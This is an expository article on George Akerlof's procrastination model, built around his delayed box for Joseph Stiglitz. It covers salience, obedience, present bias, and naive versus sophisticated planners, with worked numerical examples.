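# Akerlof's box for Stiglitz: a model of procrastination and time inconsistency

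## The undelivered box and the lecture built on it

Economists use the story of Akerlof's box, an anecdote about procrastination, to introduce time inconsistency, in which people change their minds about a plan simply because the time to carry it out has come. The story comes from George Akerlof's *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), the text of his Ely lecture to the American Economic Association. While living in India, Akerlof was supposed to mail a box of clothes to his friend and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz in the United States. For more than eight months, he put it off each morning until the next. (The two men later shared the 2001 Nobel memorial prize in economics with Michael Spence for unrelated work.) Akerlof used the episode to develop a model of procrastination and then, in the second half of the lecture, to explain how ordinary people come to obey orders they would once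 have refused.

### The box

Stiglitz visited Akerlof in India and, because of unexpected limits on carry-on luggage, left behind a box of clothes for Akerlof to send on. Akerlof estimated that mailing it would take a full day's work because of slow transactions in India and "my own ineptitude in such matters". Every morning he decided that "the next morning would be the day to send the Stiglitz box". By his own account, he valued Stiglitz's having the clothes as much as Stiglitz did, so indifference to his friend does not explain the delay.

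Akerlof never mailed the box. With a few months of his stay left, he settled on sending it home with the belongings of another friend, who had a lot to ship and would be leaving for the United States when he did.

Retellings tend to obscure the fact that Akerlof had given up on mailing the box before it went back with a friend's things. In Surowiecki's (2010) New Yorker essay *Later*, Akerlof solves the problem only shortly before going home, when a friend "happened to be sending some things back". In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) have the friend offer to take the box, and they treat the offer as an unexpected change in the costs. In Akerlof's account nobody makes an offer. In his model, he assumes from the first day that the box can travel free at the end of the year, and he gives up on mailing it once too little time remains for the clothes to be worth a day's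 work.

In the lecture, Akerlof says only that the episode happened "some years back", during a year in India. Akerlof (2001), in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons’”*, recalls spending the academic year 1967–68 there, while journals were rejecting the paper that later made his name. If that was the same stay, he was describing the episode more than twenty years later.

### Why a consistent planner would not keep choosing tomorrow

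A sensible planner may still delay a task because something more urgent comes up or circumstances change. Kleinberg and Oren mention the person who joins a gym and then breaks a leg. Economists call a person time-consistent if, when nothing unexpected happens, she still wants to carry out an earlier plan when its day comes. Time inconsistency is a change in what a person prefers to do on a given date, caused only by that date coming closer, so the broken leg doesn't count. Akerlof's delay in sending the box was time-inconsistent, because the post office was as slow on Wednesday as it had seemed on Tuesday.

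The standard description of a time-consistent person is exponential discounting, which *Now or Later?* (Crawford, 2014) traces to Frank Ramsey in 1928 and Paul Samuelson in 1937. Such a person multiplies future costs and benefits by the same factor for each period of delay. With a daily factor of 0.99, a cost of $100 counts as $100 if it falls today, $99 if it falls tomorrow and about $98 if it falls the day after. The ratio between any two consecutive days is 0.99, whether they are a year away or start today, so her plans don't change as the days get closer. If on Monday she would rather do a job on Thursday than on Friday, she will still prefer Thursday when it arrives.

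Suppose she has the box, and mailing it would take a day's work worth $100. Waiting one day reduces the weight she gives that work by $1 and deprives Stiglitz of one day's use of his clothes. If a day's use is worth clearly more than $1, she mails the box this morning. If it is worth less, she does better to wait. The same comparison favours waiting a second day and a third, so she can see on the first morning that she will leave the box for the free shipment. Except in an exact tie, she never plans to mail it tomorrow, whereas Akerlof made that plan some 240 times.

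Akerlof saw no reason to discount Stiglitz's use of the box, which makes the consistent choice even simpler. Mailing takes one day's work whenever it happens, and each day of waiting loses a day's use. Kleinberg and Oren, whose version leaves out the free shipment, show that the combined burden of work and lost use is lowest if the box is mailed on the first day. When the free shipment is included, a consistent planner's only other reasonable choice is to decide at the outset that a year's use of some old clothes is not worth a day's work, and wait for the shipment.

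Impatience, if it means a steady preference for later effort, does not explain this kind of procrastination, however strong it is. Fischer (1999) makes the general point in *Read This Paper Even Later* that time-consistent preferences can produce delay but cannot explain procrastination that a person experiences as a problem. An explanation has to include something that makes today's effort look different from the same effort tomorrow.

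### Vividness

Akerlof took the idea of salience from cognitive psychology. Salience is the vividness of a cost, a benefit or a piece of information, which can give it more weight than it deserves. He introduces it with a thought experiment from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. You want to buy a solid, economical car and have narrowed the choice to a Volvo or a Saab. You read in *Consumer Reports* that its experts consider the Volvo mechanically superior and its readers report fewer repairs, so you decide on the Volvo. Before you reach the dealer, you meet an acquaintance at a cocktail party who is appalled by your choice. His brother-in-law had a Volvo whose fuel injection failed, then the rear end, then the transmission and the clutch, and he sold it for junk after three years.

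The brother-in-law's car adds one case to a survey that already covers a great many, so it hardly changes the average repair record. Nisbett and Ross expected it to shake most buyers anyway.

Akerlof backs the intuition with an experiment that Eugene Borgida and Nisbett published in 1977. They asked first-year students at the University of Michigan who intended to major in psychology which psychology courses they wanted to take. A control group saw only the average ratings that earlier students had given the courses. Other students also heard a panel of advanced students talk about the courses, and the experimenters had picked panellists whose opinions matched the averages. The students who heard the panel chose a larger share of courses with above-average ratings. This supports Akerlof's point that people respond more to a message when it is vivid, even if the message hardly differs. It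 is slightly awkward evidence for a theory of error, though, because the vivid presentation moved students towards the better-rated courses.

Akerlof himself extends the idea from Volvo buyers to the box. The buyers misjudge evidence about the world, whereas he misjudged how burdensome his own effort would be, depending on when he had to make it. He supports this step by introspection. When he woke each day, the things he would have to give up to spend that day mailing the box "seemed important and pressing", while the things he would be doing several days later "remained vague and seemed less vivid". He therefore exaggerated the cost of mailing the box today relative to any later day (the model makes the exaggeration a fixed fraction of the cost), and did not foresee that he would do the same the next morning.

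### Small errors that point the same way

Each morning's delay was a minor mistake. Akerlof was busy, and one more day without a box of spare clothes is no great hardship, so each decision to wait would have looked defensible on its own. Akerlof argues that although each choice may be close to the best one, "the cumulative effect of a series of repeated errors may be quite large".

Akerlof overestimated the effort of mailing the box every morning, and for the same reason each time. If his errors had been random, he would have underestimated the effort on some mornings, and on one of those, probably within the first week or two, he would have mailed the box. Because the same error recurred, it could be small and still cause a long delay. This is also why he could keep his decision makers "quite close to the intelligent, well-informed individuals usually assumed in economic analysis". An economist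 who assumes that slight mistakes do only slight harm overlooks the case in which one mistake recurs for months.

### From delay to obedience

In the second half of the lecture, Akerlof applies the idea of small related errors to obedience. In procrastination, an act is vivid because it happens today, but he proposes that in obedience an act is more vivid the further it departs from what the person has done before.

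His model case is the series of experiments by the social psychologist Stanley Milgram, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give electric shocks to a learner who made mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an accomplice, and the shocks were not real. According to the Dublin Review of Books, the volunteer, acting as teacher, gave 15 volts for the first wrong answer and a stronger shock for each later one, up to a 450-volt switch marked XXX. Milgram counted volunteers as obedient only if they reached that last switch.

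Akerlof supposes that people dislike disobeying, and that they feel an order is wrong mainly when it goes far beyond their last act. To use made-up numbers, a volunteer might find refusing the experimenter as unpleasant as going 20 volts beyond the shock he has just given. He would refuse an order to begin at 450 volts, but if he were told to begin at 15 and go up by 15 each time, he would find each step less unpleasant than refusing, because he compares it with the last one. He would reach 450 through a series of decisions, none of which looked like the decision to give 450 volts. A leader who chooses the size of the steps well can therefore bring people to do things that are, in Akerlof's phrase, "contrary to their true moral values".

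The experiment is consistent with this account but does not prove it. All volunteers in the standard procedure followed the same gradual scale, so they may have obeyed as much because of the experimenter's authority as because the steps were small.

Akerlof also thought that people outside the laboratory are often isolated as Milgram's subjects were, with nobody at hand to offer another view. One of his historical cases is Stalin's rise to power, for which he relies on Isaac Deutscher's 1949 biography. The Bolsheviks had made loyalty to party discipline a condition of membership, and had split from the Mensheviks over it. As Stalin forced the peasants into collective farms and silenced dissenters, his old comrades stood by, "perhaps not quite agreeing, but not actively disagreeing either". They had taken part in each decision, and each one had shifted their idea of what was normal. Akerlof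 contrasts them with Stalin's wife, Nadia Alliluyeva, the daughter of an early Bolshevik. She had withdrawn from political decisions, so she could still see how far the Bolsheviks had moved from their original ideals. By his account, she objected to collectivization at a party, Stalin answered her savagely, and she killed herself that night.

The contrast is striking, but it is weak evidence. Fear would also have kept the comrades quiet, and a suicide in an unhappy marriage has other possible causes.

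### What choices reveal

Economists commonly infer what people prefer from what they choose, a principle called revealed preference. If a shopper takes an apple when she could have had a pear, they take this to mean that she prefers the apple. By this principle, Akerlof preferred not to mail the box on each of the 240 mornings he put it off. He rejects that inference, arguing that people caught in such sequences "are not maximizing their 'true' utility", so an observer cannot conclude that they wanted what they chose.

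Anderson and Block (1995), in *Procrastination, Obedience, and Public Policy*, reply that Akerlof gave up the principle needlessly. They argue that people are rational maximizers who sometimes make mistakes because information is costly, and that this explains all of his major examples without salience. The reply is partly plausible for the box, since the clothes may never have been worth a day's work and waiting for the free shipment may have been right from the start. But it doesn't explain why he kept resolving to go the next day. Costly information could explain why he misjudged his own behaviour in the first week, but by the sixth month he had ample evidence, without having to look for it, that he didn't keep such resolutions.

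If choices can mislead in this way, people may be, as Akerlof wrote, "better off if their options are limited". Few economists would say this of a consistent planner, who can always ignore an option she does not want. Akerlof applied the idea to policy. Compulsory pensions may serve people better than voluntary saving, because the sacrifice of saving is immediate while the benefit comes only in old age. For alcohol and drugs, economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm that users cause to others, on the assumption that users have already weighed the harm to themselves. Akerlof doubted that they had, and held that prohibition might be preferable. He also argued that managers must set schedules and deadlines as well as get the pay right, a task that textbooks had neglected.

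The "may" in each of these proposals is necessary. Showing that people choose badly for themselves does not show that a legislature or a manager will choose better for them, and prohibition has its own drawbacks. In the abstract of a working-paper version dated June 1991, Akerlof suggested a milder response to the dangers of obedience, which was to limit how far people commit themselves at the beginning and keep giving them information that contradicts the course they are on.

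## How a slight overweighting of today's effort causes months of delay

In Akerlof's model, mailing the box on any day before he leaves India takes a day's work, which he values at c. On the day he leaves, T days after Stiglitz left the box with him, it can travel free in the friend's shipment. Each day that Stiglitz has his clothes is worth x, with no discounting of later days. Akerlof exaggerates the burden of work he would have to do today by a fraction s, the salience markup, so a day's work feels like c when it lies in the future and like (1 + s)c on the day itself.

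### Why he postpones, and when he gives up

Suppose it is the morning of day t. If he mails the box today, Stiglitz gains the use of his clothes for the T − t days that remain. (Time in transit drops out of the comparison if the free shipment is equally slow, so take the box to arrive on the day it leaves.) Mailing it today therefore seems worth

x(T − t) − (1 + s)c,

and mailing it tomorrow seems worth

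x(T − t − 1) − c.

By waiting a day, Akerlof loses one day's use of the box, worth x, but avoids the extra weight he puts on today's effort, sc. Tomorrow looks better than today by sc − x, so he postpones whenever sc is greater than x. This condition doesn't depend on the date t, so if he postpones on the first morning, he will have the same reason to postpone on the second and the hundredth. He always plans to do the work tomorrow rather than next week, because it looks equally hard on every future day and each further day of waiting loses another x.

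He can also leave the box for the free shipment, which takes no work but provides no extra use. Mailing is better only while the remaining use is worth more than the work, that is, while x(T − t) exceeds c. The two options are equal on day T − c/x, and after that even a person with no bias would keep the box until departure.

Akerlof's own symbol for the exaggeration is δ. *Akerlof on Procrastination* (2025), a hostile blog commentary, reproduces the passage of the lecture in which he overvalues today's cost "by a factor of" δ, though it misprints the symbol as an 8. The phrase alone could mean that δ is the markup (0.025 for a cost that feels 2.5% too high) or the whole multiple (1.025). Kleinberg and Oren use a multiple, b, and derive the condition (b − 1)c > x. This is the rule above with s = b − 1, so Akerlof behaves the same way under either notation.

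### An illustration

In an example with invented numbers, the departure is 365 days away, a day's work is worth $100, a day's use of the clothes is worth $1, and the markup is 2.5%, so today's work feels like $102.50. Mailing the box on day 0 would provide $365 of use for $100 of work, an actual net gain of $265. To Akerlof, the gain seems to be $262.50, while the gain from mailing it tomorrow seems to be $264, so he decides to mail it tomorrow.

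| Morning | Mailing today seems worth | Mailing tomorrow seems worth | Mailing today is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | $262.50 | $264 | $265 |
| Day 100 | $162.50 | $164 | $165 |
| Day 200 | $62.50 | $64 | $65 |
| Day 263 | −$0.50 | $1 | $2 |
| Day 265 | −$2.50 | −$1 | $0 |

By day 263, mailing the box that day seems worse to him than never mailing it, but he still expects to gain $1 by mailing it the next day. Two days later, waiting until the next day to mail it also seems like a loss, so he settles for the free shipment. He has put the job off 265 times, losing only $1 of use each time. Together, the delays have used up the $265 he could have gained by mailing the box on the first day, although he never overestimated the cost of the work by more than $2.50.

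Akerlof would never send the box if he overweighted today's effort by more than 1%. At 0.9%, he would send it on the first morning. Raising the overweighting to 50% would not lengthen the delay, so a long delay does not imply a strong bias.

We can roughly estimate the markup needed in the real Akerlof's case from the date he gave up. If he had the box for about a year and gave up somewhere between day 240 and day 275, the rule for T − c/x implies that he valued a day's work at between 90 and 125 days' use of the clothes. A markup of about 1% would then have been enough to make him keep putting off the job.

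The markup needed to cause delay, x/c, falls as the job gets bigger. According to *Akerlof on Procrastination*, mailing a parcel in the United States takes five or ten minutes. Ten minutes of an eight-hour day worth $100 is about $2, and Akerlof would have had to exaggerate that cost by nearly half before he preferred to lose a day's use of the box. The same slight bias that made him eight months late in India could therefore have caused no delay in the United States.

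Kleinberg and Oren represent a task as a network of steps, each requiring some effort, and compare the route that takes the least total effort with the one a present-biased person takes. Such a person gives the present moment extra weight over all later ones and does not foresee doing the same in the future. Kleinberg and Oren show, roughly, that if this person's total effort is a large enough multiple of the minimum, the network must contain a large copy of Akerlof's problem, in which the same way of finishing stays open day after day and the person keeps passing it by.

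### What each part of the model contributes

In *Read This Paper Even Later*, Fischer identifies four ingredients of Akerlof's model: a salient present, salient costs, imperfect foresight and an indivisible task.

The salient present is what reverses his plans, because the markup moves to each new day as it arrives.

In the model, effort is salient but benefits are not, so Akerlof exaggerates the work of sending the box today but values the use of the clothes correctly. Exaggerating today's benefit too would change little, because only one day's use of the clothes falls today. The markup on effort needed to make him delay would rise from 1% to 1.01%. The change would matter much more for a task with an immediate reward, because the reward would look larger along with the effort.

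Fischer also considers salient costs without a salient present. In this case, a student discounts future leisure more steeply than her grade. She wants to write an excellent paper in the last week of term, but she knows that she would settle for a pass once that week came, so she starts earlier than she would like.

A person keeps believing that she will go tomorrow because her foresight is imperfect. Fischer points out that if she knew she would want to postpone again every day, she would do the job at once.

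Akerlof put off the whole job because it couldn't be split across days. Suppose the post office had instead required a hundred short visits on separate days, each taking $1 worth of work. He would have overestimated the cost of today's visit by only 2.5 cents, while skipping it would have delayed the box by a day, at a cost of $1, so he would have gone.

When people can divide a task as they like, procrastinating usually means doing more of the work as the deadline approaches. Fischer models someone who has ten weeks to finish a task that averages four hours a day, and who gives today 50% more weight than any later day. This person correctly foresees their own behaviour and still leaves too much of the work to the end. So although putting off a single job indefinitely requires poor foresight, people can procrastinate on other kinds of work without it.

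### Could the delay have been rational?

Anderson and Block, who hold that ordinary rational choice explains all of Akerlof's major examples, expected more from the work of Israel Kirzner, an economist who studied how people notice opportunities. Waiting to send the box might have been worthwhile, because a traveller willing to take it for free might have turned up any day. *Akerlof on Procrastination* stresses that plenty of Americans came and went through Delhi, and that Indian students leaving on scholarships would have been delighted to do two rising professors a favour.

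Let p be the chance of finding such a carrier on any given day. Waiting a day costs x and saves c with probability p, so waiting is rational if pc is greater than x. With the illustrative numbers, p has to exceed 1%. At 2% a day, a carrier would turn up after 50 days on average, and a rational person would give up $50 of use to save $100 of work. This rule has the same form as the rule for procrastination, but p replaces the extra weight given to today's effort. Somebody who knew only that the box had not been sent could not tell whether the owner was procrastinating or rationally waiting for a carrier.

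Akerlof's plans each morning help to distinguish procrastination from waiting for a carrier. A person who is waiting for a carrier plans to keep the box until one appears. If the chance of finding one is the same every day, waiting will be as sensible tomorrow as it is today, so she has no reason to plan a trip to the post office for the next morning. She might plan one if she knew that a conference with many American guests was ending tonight, but she is very unlikely to have such a reason 240 days in a row.

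The length of the delay also counts against this explanation. If the chance of meeting a carrier is 2% a day, the probability of meeting none in 240 days is below 1%. Even at 1% a day, it is only about 9%. After several months without meeting one, a rational person would have started to suspect that carriers were rarer than she had thought.

The risk that the Indian post would lose the parcel, which the blog also stresses, does not explain the delay either. It could justify never mailing the box, but not waiting a day, because a parcel sent tomorrow is as likely to be lost as one sent today.

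A better candidate is a cost that varies. *Incentives for procrastinators* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) studies how to motivate people whose cost of doing a task changes at random, and in its setting waiting is efficient while the cost is high. Suppose that going to the post office costs $80 of work on half of all mornings and $120 on the other half. On a $120 morning, a time-consistent person waits, since the next $80 morning is two days away on average, and she may sincerely hope to go tomorrow. But she goes on the first $80 morning. Varying costs can therefore explain a delay of a few days, but they would have to follow a very unusual pattern to explain a delay of eight months.

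This explanation assumes that Akerlof meant his resolutions to send the box. *Akerlof on Procrastination* compares such resolutions to a smoker's promise to quit tomorrow and calls them hypocrisy. If Akerlof never intended to send the box, he had no plan to reverse, and the only evidence of his intention is his own recollection.

Rational choice explains delay better when people can spread the work over many days. Fischer (1999), in *Read This Paper Later*, treats a student's free time before a deadline as a stock to use up, like oil in the ground. A student with R hours of work due in T days has 24T − R hours of leisure, counting sleep. If she is impatient, she uses more of it early and works longer hours as the deadline approaches.

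The model fits several observations by psychologists. Students do easier tasks first, as expected if they prefer to put off unpleasant work. Habitual procrastinators miss more deadlines, and in the model impatient students miss more because they take longer over the first stage of a project and discover late how much work remains.

The difficulty with this explanation is how much impatience it requires. Suppose a student's daily leisure shrinks by 1% a day as the deadline approaches, which Fischer thinks is slower than what students actually do. On a standard assumption about how far people tolerate uneven leisure, she must discount the future by 1% a day, which Fischer puts at nearly 3,800% a year. The higher estimates of discount rates from people's actual behaviour, such as their purchases of durable goods, are around 300% a year. Competing assignments or an unpleasant first step can explain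 some of the difference.

However, a rational person, no matter how impatient, does not wish to delay less than she plans to. At the end of term, every student wishes she had already done more of the work, and Fischer sees nothing irrational in that. It is different if she looks ahead to next term and wishes she would delay less than she expects to. In a 1984 survey of American students that Fischer cites, 65% wanted to procrastinate less on term papers.

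### Small losses without a bias towards the present

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou (2007), in *Understanding procrastination*, agrees that genuine procrastination exists but explains it by preference loops. A person has a preference loop if, for instance, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so she cannot rank the three from best to worst. Andreou allows that a loop may be short-lived or stable, and a person with a stable loop can procrastinate disastrously even though her preferences never change.

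Andreou's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with Warren Quinn's thought experiment of the self-torturer. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week he may try out all the settings, and then he either stays where he is or moves up by one. Each move earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

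At each setting, he prefers the next one, because it feels the same and pays him another $10,000. Yet the highest settings are excruciating, and he would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million. If he follows his preference each week, he ends up in so much pain that he would give up all the money to escape it.

Like Akerlof, the self-torturer ends up badly off through a series of steps that each seem harmless, but he receives $10,000 for each one. Akerlof gains nothing by putting off the box, since mailing it takes the same day's work tomorrow as today. He waits only because he gives today's effort extra weight. Akerlof also changes his mind. On Monday he would rather mail the box on Tuesday than on Wednesday, but on Tuesday he would rather wait for Wednesday. The self-torturer already prefers stopping at 501 to stopping at 500 in the first week, and he will still prefer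 it if he gets there. Akerlof also misjudges his future behaviour, which the self-torturer need not do.

Andreou's explanation therefore suits tasks in which each postponement brings a real benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of writing a book, taken from the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman. No single session decides whether the book gets written, and on many days the author would reasonably prefer to do something else. If she does something else on all of those days, the book won't get written. Mailing the box is different because one day's work is enough, whichever day Akerlof does it.

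Some philosophers deny that the self-torturer can reasonably prefer the next setting at every point. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, gives the standard choice theory reply. Each further $10,000 means less to him as he gets richer, while each further step may add as much pain as the one before. At some setting, the next payment is no longer worth the added pain, and a rational person stops there, just as economists would let pollution rise only until another unit did more harm than good.

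Budolfson grants that the error is tempting. Many people at the best setting would think it reasonable to go one step further for $10,000, because the increase in pain seems insignificant. Budolfson also does not expect anyone to find the best setting by trying them all beforehand, since a short trial does not show what it is like to live with the pain.

If this reply is right, the self-torturer is more like Akerlof than the loop suggests. Every week the self-torturer makes a small mistake in the same direction by treating a pain he cannot notice as no pain at all, though not because the present is vivid. Both kinds of mistake could have delayed the box. Suppose Akerlof valued a year's use of the clothes at $365 but valued any single lost day at only 50 cents. A markup of just over 0.5% on today's effort would then have been enough to keep him planning to go tomorrow.

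## Foreseeing one's own delay, and the theory that followed

Akerlof keeps the box because he believes each morning that he will mail it the next day. Most economists who modelled changing preferences in those years assumed instead that people foresee their own changes of mind. Under that assumption, a person with the same bias as Akerlof would mail the box almost at once.

### From Strotz to present bias

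In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson credits Robert Strotz with the first formal economic theory of commitment, published in 1956. Strotz showed that people who do not discount exponentially will want to restrict their own later choices, which economists call using a commitment device. He gave himself as an example, since he took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine even though this meant giving up interest he could have used.

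Strotz also distinguished two kinds of people whose preferences change. Economists now call people naive if they are unaware that they will be present-biased in future, and sophisticated if they are fully aware of it. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, note that Strotz's formal analysis covered only sophisticated people. Robert Pollak analysed naive people in 1968, but only as a step towards a result about sophisticated ones. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge that Akerlof "was the first to seriously consider implications of naïvete", although he did not frame his analysis in terms of present bias.

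Economists now use a formula that Edmund Phelps and Pollak developed in 1968 to study how much a generation saves if it cares more about itself than about any of its descendants. In his 1994 dissertation and the 1997 article, Laibson applied it to a single person at different dates. His consumer can put some of her wealth in an asset that takes one period to sell, so that she cannot spend it on impulse in the next period. Laibson notes that Akerlof had analysed a special case of the same preferences, but with a decision maker who does not foresee his reversals.

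In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin compared naive and sophisticated people directly. They also coined the term "present-biased preferences".

### The β–δ model

In the β–δ model, a person gives utility now a weight of 1, and utility n periods ahead a weight of

β × δⁿ.

δ is ordinary impatience, which compounds with each period, and β is present bias, which applies once to everything after the present. If β is 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is 0.9 and δ is 0.99, today has a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.891 and the day after 0.882. The weight falls by 11% between today and tomorrow and by 1% a day after that.

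Economists need the second parameter because exponential discounting compounds a slight preference for today into a large one over a year. Suppose someone cares 1% more about today than about tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate in *Present Bias* that if she discounted exponentially, she would give a day one year away a weight of only 0.026, and nobody cares forty times as much about now as about next year. With β at 0.99 and δ at 1, she can have the same slight preference for today and still give next year a weight of 0.99. A bias of about that size would have been enough for Akerlof to keep putting off sending the box.

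To put the box into this model, set δ to 1 and β to 1/(1 + s). A markup of 2.5% gives a β of about 0.976. Akerlof's model raises today's effort to $102.50 and leaves everything else alone, whereas the β–δ model leaves today's effort at $100 and shrinks everything later, including Stiglitz's use of his clothes. On day 0, mailing the box today now seems worth $256.10 and mailing it tomorrow $257.56, instead of $262.50 and $264. Both figures have fallen by the same proportion, so he still chooses tomorrow. (This counts all use of the clothes as later.)

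The two models differ when the reward is immediate. A person who exaggerates only today's effort has no reason to eat a cake she had planned to refuse. In the β–δ model she may well eat it, because she gives the later harm less weight than the immediate pleasure.

Akerlof treats the bias as a mistake about costs, so the true cost of mailing the box is $100 and the loss from delay is easy to define. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat it as part of what a person wants, so her wishes on different days conflict and an economist has to decide which ones count. They favour the judgement she would make in advance, with β set to 1. For the box, this gives a loss of $265, the same as on Akerlof's view.

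### The box in the hands of a sophisticated person

Suppose a sophisticated woman has the box, with the same 2.5% markup and the same costs. She knows she will exaggerate the effort on every future morning too, so she can't assume she will go tomorrow. She has to work out what she would do on the last days and reason backwards.

| Morning | Mailing today seems worth | If she waits, she will mail it on | Waiting seems worth | Choice |
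|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 263 | −$0.50 | never | $0 | keep it |
| Day 262 | $0.50 | never | $0 | mail it |
| Day 261 | $1.50 | day 262 | $3 | wait |
| Day 260 | $2.50 | day 262 | $3 | wait |
| Day 259 | $3.50 | day 262 | $3 | mail it |

From day 263 onwards she would leave the box for the free shipment. On day 262 her choice is therefore to mail it now or never, and she mails it. Knowing this, she would wait on days 261 and 260. On day 259, however, waiting until day 262 would cost three days' use, worth $3, and spare her only the $2.50 by which she exaggerates the cost of mailing it that day, so she would mail it. The same reasoning repeats every three days, so she would also mail the box if it were still unsent on day 256, 253 and so on back to day 1.

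On day 0 she waits, correctly expecting to go the next morning. On day 1 she goes, because she knows her next chance is day 4. She loses $1, while the naive Akerlof, with the same bias, loses $265.

In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) show that this cycle is general. A sophisticated person will tolerate a delay only up to some maximum, here two days, and acts whenever waiting would mean a longer one. The day she mails the box depends on the deadline. If the departure were a day later, she would mail it on day 2, but she would never be more than two days late.

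The comparison poses a problem for Akerlof's proposal that people may be better off with fewer options, because voluntary commitment devices don't help the person who needs them most. A rule requiring him to mail the box on day 0 would have saved him $265, but he would have seen no need for it because he expected to mail the box on day 1. The sophisticated woman would not want the rule either, because she does mail it on day 1.

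### Knowing most of the truth

Real people probably fall between the two extremes. *Choice and Procrastination* introduced a formal model of the partially naive person, who knows that she will be present-biased in the future but underestimates how much. Her actual bias is β, but she expects a milder one, between β and 1.

Partly foreseeing one's own delay may help very little. Suppose the woman's markup is actually 2.5% every day. If she expects it to be 2.1% in future, she still predicts that she would let two days pass but not three, so she mails the box on day 1 as before. If she expects 1.9%, she predicts that she would let only one day pass. Every morning she then believes that she will mail the box within two days, a delay she can accept, so she never mails it.

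O'Donoghue and Rabin prove in general that, for any given task worth doing, a person who is close enough to sophisticated will not put it off forever. They also prove that, however small her shortfall in self-knowledge, there is some such task that she will put off forever. If a day's use of the clothes were worth $2.45, expecting a markup of 2.4% instead of 2.5% would keep her waiting for months.

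This partly answers an obvious objection to the naive model, that anyone would learn from a few weeks of broken resolutions. O'Donoghue and Rabin accept that people learn, but suspect that they learn slowly and fail to apply the lesson to the next task. In *Doing It Now or Later* they appeal to the familiar experience of knowing that we are usually too optimistic about finishing projects, yet still being too optimistic about the present one. This evidence is introspective, and it would be surprising if Akerlof had learned nothing from the same box in 240 mornings. But in the example, he could have discovered three-quarters of his bias and still kept the box.

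### When foresight makes things worse

Sophistication helps get the box sent because the effort comes first and the benefit later. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that sophistication can do harm when the reward comes first.

In their example, a person has a coupon for one film over the next four Saturdays. The cinema is showing a mediocre film, then a good one, then a great one and finally one with Johnny Depp, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. Her β is one half, and she does not otherwise discount the future. A time-consistent person waits for the last film. A naive person intends to wait, but on the third Saturday the last film seems worth only 6.5 to her, so she uses the coupon on the one worth 8.

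A sophisticated person foresees that on the third Saturday she would give in and see the great film. On the second Saturday, she would therefore choose between the good film, worth 5, and waiting for the great one, which would seem worth only 4. She would see the good film. So on the first Saturday she compares the mediocre film, worth 3, with waiting for the good one, which seems worth half of 5, and she sees the mediocre film.

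A slight bias can have the same effect if there are enough steps. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth $100 today, gains $1 a day for 100 days and then spoils. With a bias of 2.5%, a naive person keeps meaning to wait until the end but drinks it on day 96, when it is worth $196. A sophisticated person knows that she would drink it on day 99 if she still had it, and therefore on day 98, and so on back to today, so she drinks it today, when it is worth $100.

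O'Donoghue and Rabin's general theorem concerns an activity that a person must do exactly once, with a ceiling on how large any cost or reward can be. If the costs are immediate, the worst loss a sophisticated person can suffer approaches zero as her bias does, while a naive person with any bias can lose up to twice the ceiling, the largest loss possible. If the rewards are immediate, the results are reversed. The large losses come from compounding many small errors, which a naive person makes by putting off a cost day after day, and a sophisticated person by reasoning backwards through a long series of occasions when she expects to give in.

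The result for sophisticated people is the more fragile of the two. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's future behaviour could disrupt the backward reasoning. Few people plan a hundred steps back from a deadline anyway. The ranking also no longer holds when a person has to do the activity more than once.

Even with immediate costs, foresight doesn't always lead to the best choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a student who must write a paper on Friday night, Saturday or Sunday, and for whom Saturday would be best. If she is sophisticated, she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss the game she most wants to watch, so she writes a poorer paper on Friday.

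### A better option that stops people acting

So far the person has had one task and has chosen only when to do it. In *Choice and Procrastination* she also chooses which task to do. She picks the one with the greatest long-run benefit after costs, but whether she then does it depends mainly on how its immediate cost compares with what she loses by waiting one more period.

In O'Donoghue and Rabin's numerical example, a naive person has a β of 0.6 and a δ of 0.8. One task costs her nothing and yields 22 in every later period. Another costs 40 and yields 40 in every later period. She can do only one of them, and only once. With this δ, a yield of 1 in every later period is worth 4 before she applies β.

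Doing the free task today seems worth 0.6 × 88, or 52.8. The costly task seems worth 0.6 × 160 − 40, or 56, if she does it today, and 0.6 × 0.8 × 120, or 57.6, if she does it tomorrow. So she plans to do the costly task tomorrow. The figures are the same every day, so she never does either. If the free task had been the only one, she would have done it immediately.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that this can happen to anyone who is even slightly naive. For any set of tasks she could choose from, there is another task that would stop her from acting if it were added. This can't happen to a fully sophisticated person, because she can see that she would never get round to the better task. In one of their examples, a saver could easily move her money from an account paying 1% to one paying 6%, but leaves it where it is because she keeps planning to look for one paying 6.2%.

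Raising the stakes does not always reduce procrastination. If both tasks in the example yielded half as much, she would do the free one at once. At the original yields she does nothing, and if both yielded twice as much she would do the costly one at once. As the yields rise, she first switches to planning the costly task, but she has enough reason to carry out that plan only when they rise further.

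### Tasks as networks

Akerlof's story of the box doesn't show how bad procrastination can get in other tasks. Kleinberg and Oren answer that question with their networks, in which each node is a state of progress and each arrow is a step with a cost. At every node, a naive person counts the next step at full cost and all later steps at β times their cost. She takes the first step of the path with the lowest total, then calculates again.

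Suppose β is one half and there are three routes to the goal. The first has steps that take 16, 2 and 2 units of effort. The other two share a first step of 8, then continue with either 8 and 8 or 2 and 16. At the start, the three routes seem to take 18, 16 and 17 units, so she takes the shared step, intending to continue with 8 and 8. After that step, 8 and 8 seems to take 12 units and 2 and 16 seems to take 10, so she switches. Her total effort is 26 units, while the easiest route, the first, would have taken 20.

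The network for the box has a node for each day on which the box is still unsent and one for "sent". Each day has an arrow to the next day and another to "sent". The network looks like a fan, with the days along its edge and the arrows to "sent" as its ribs.

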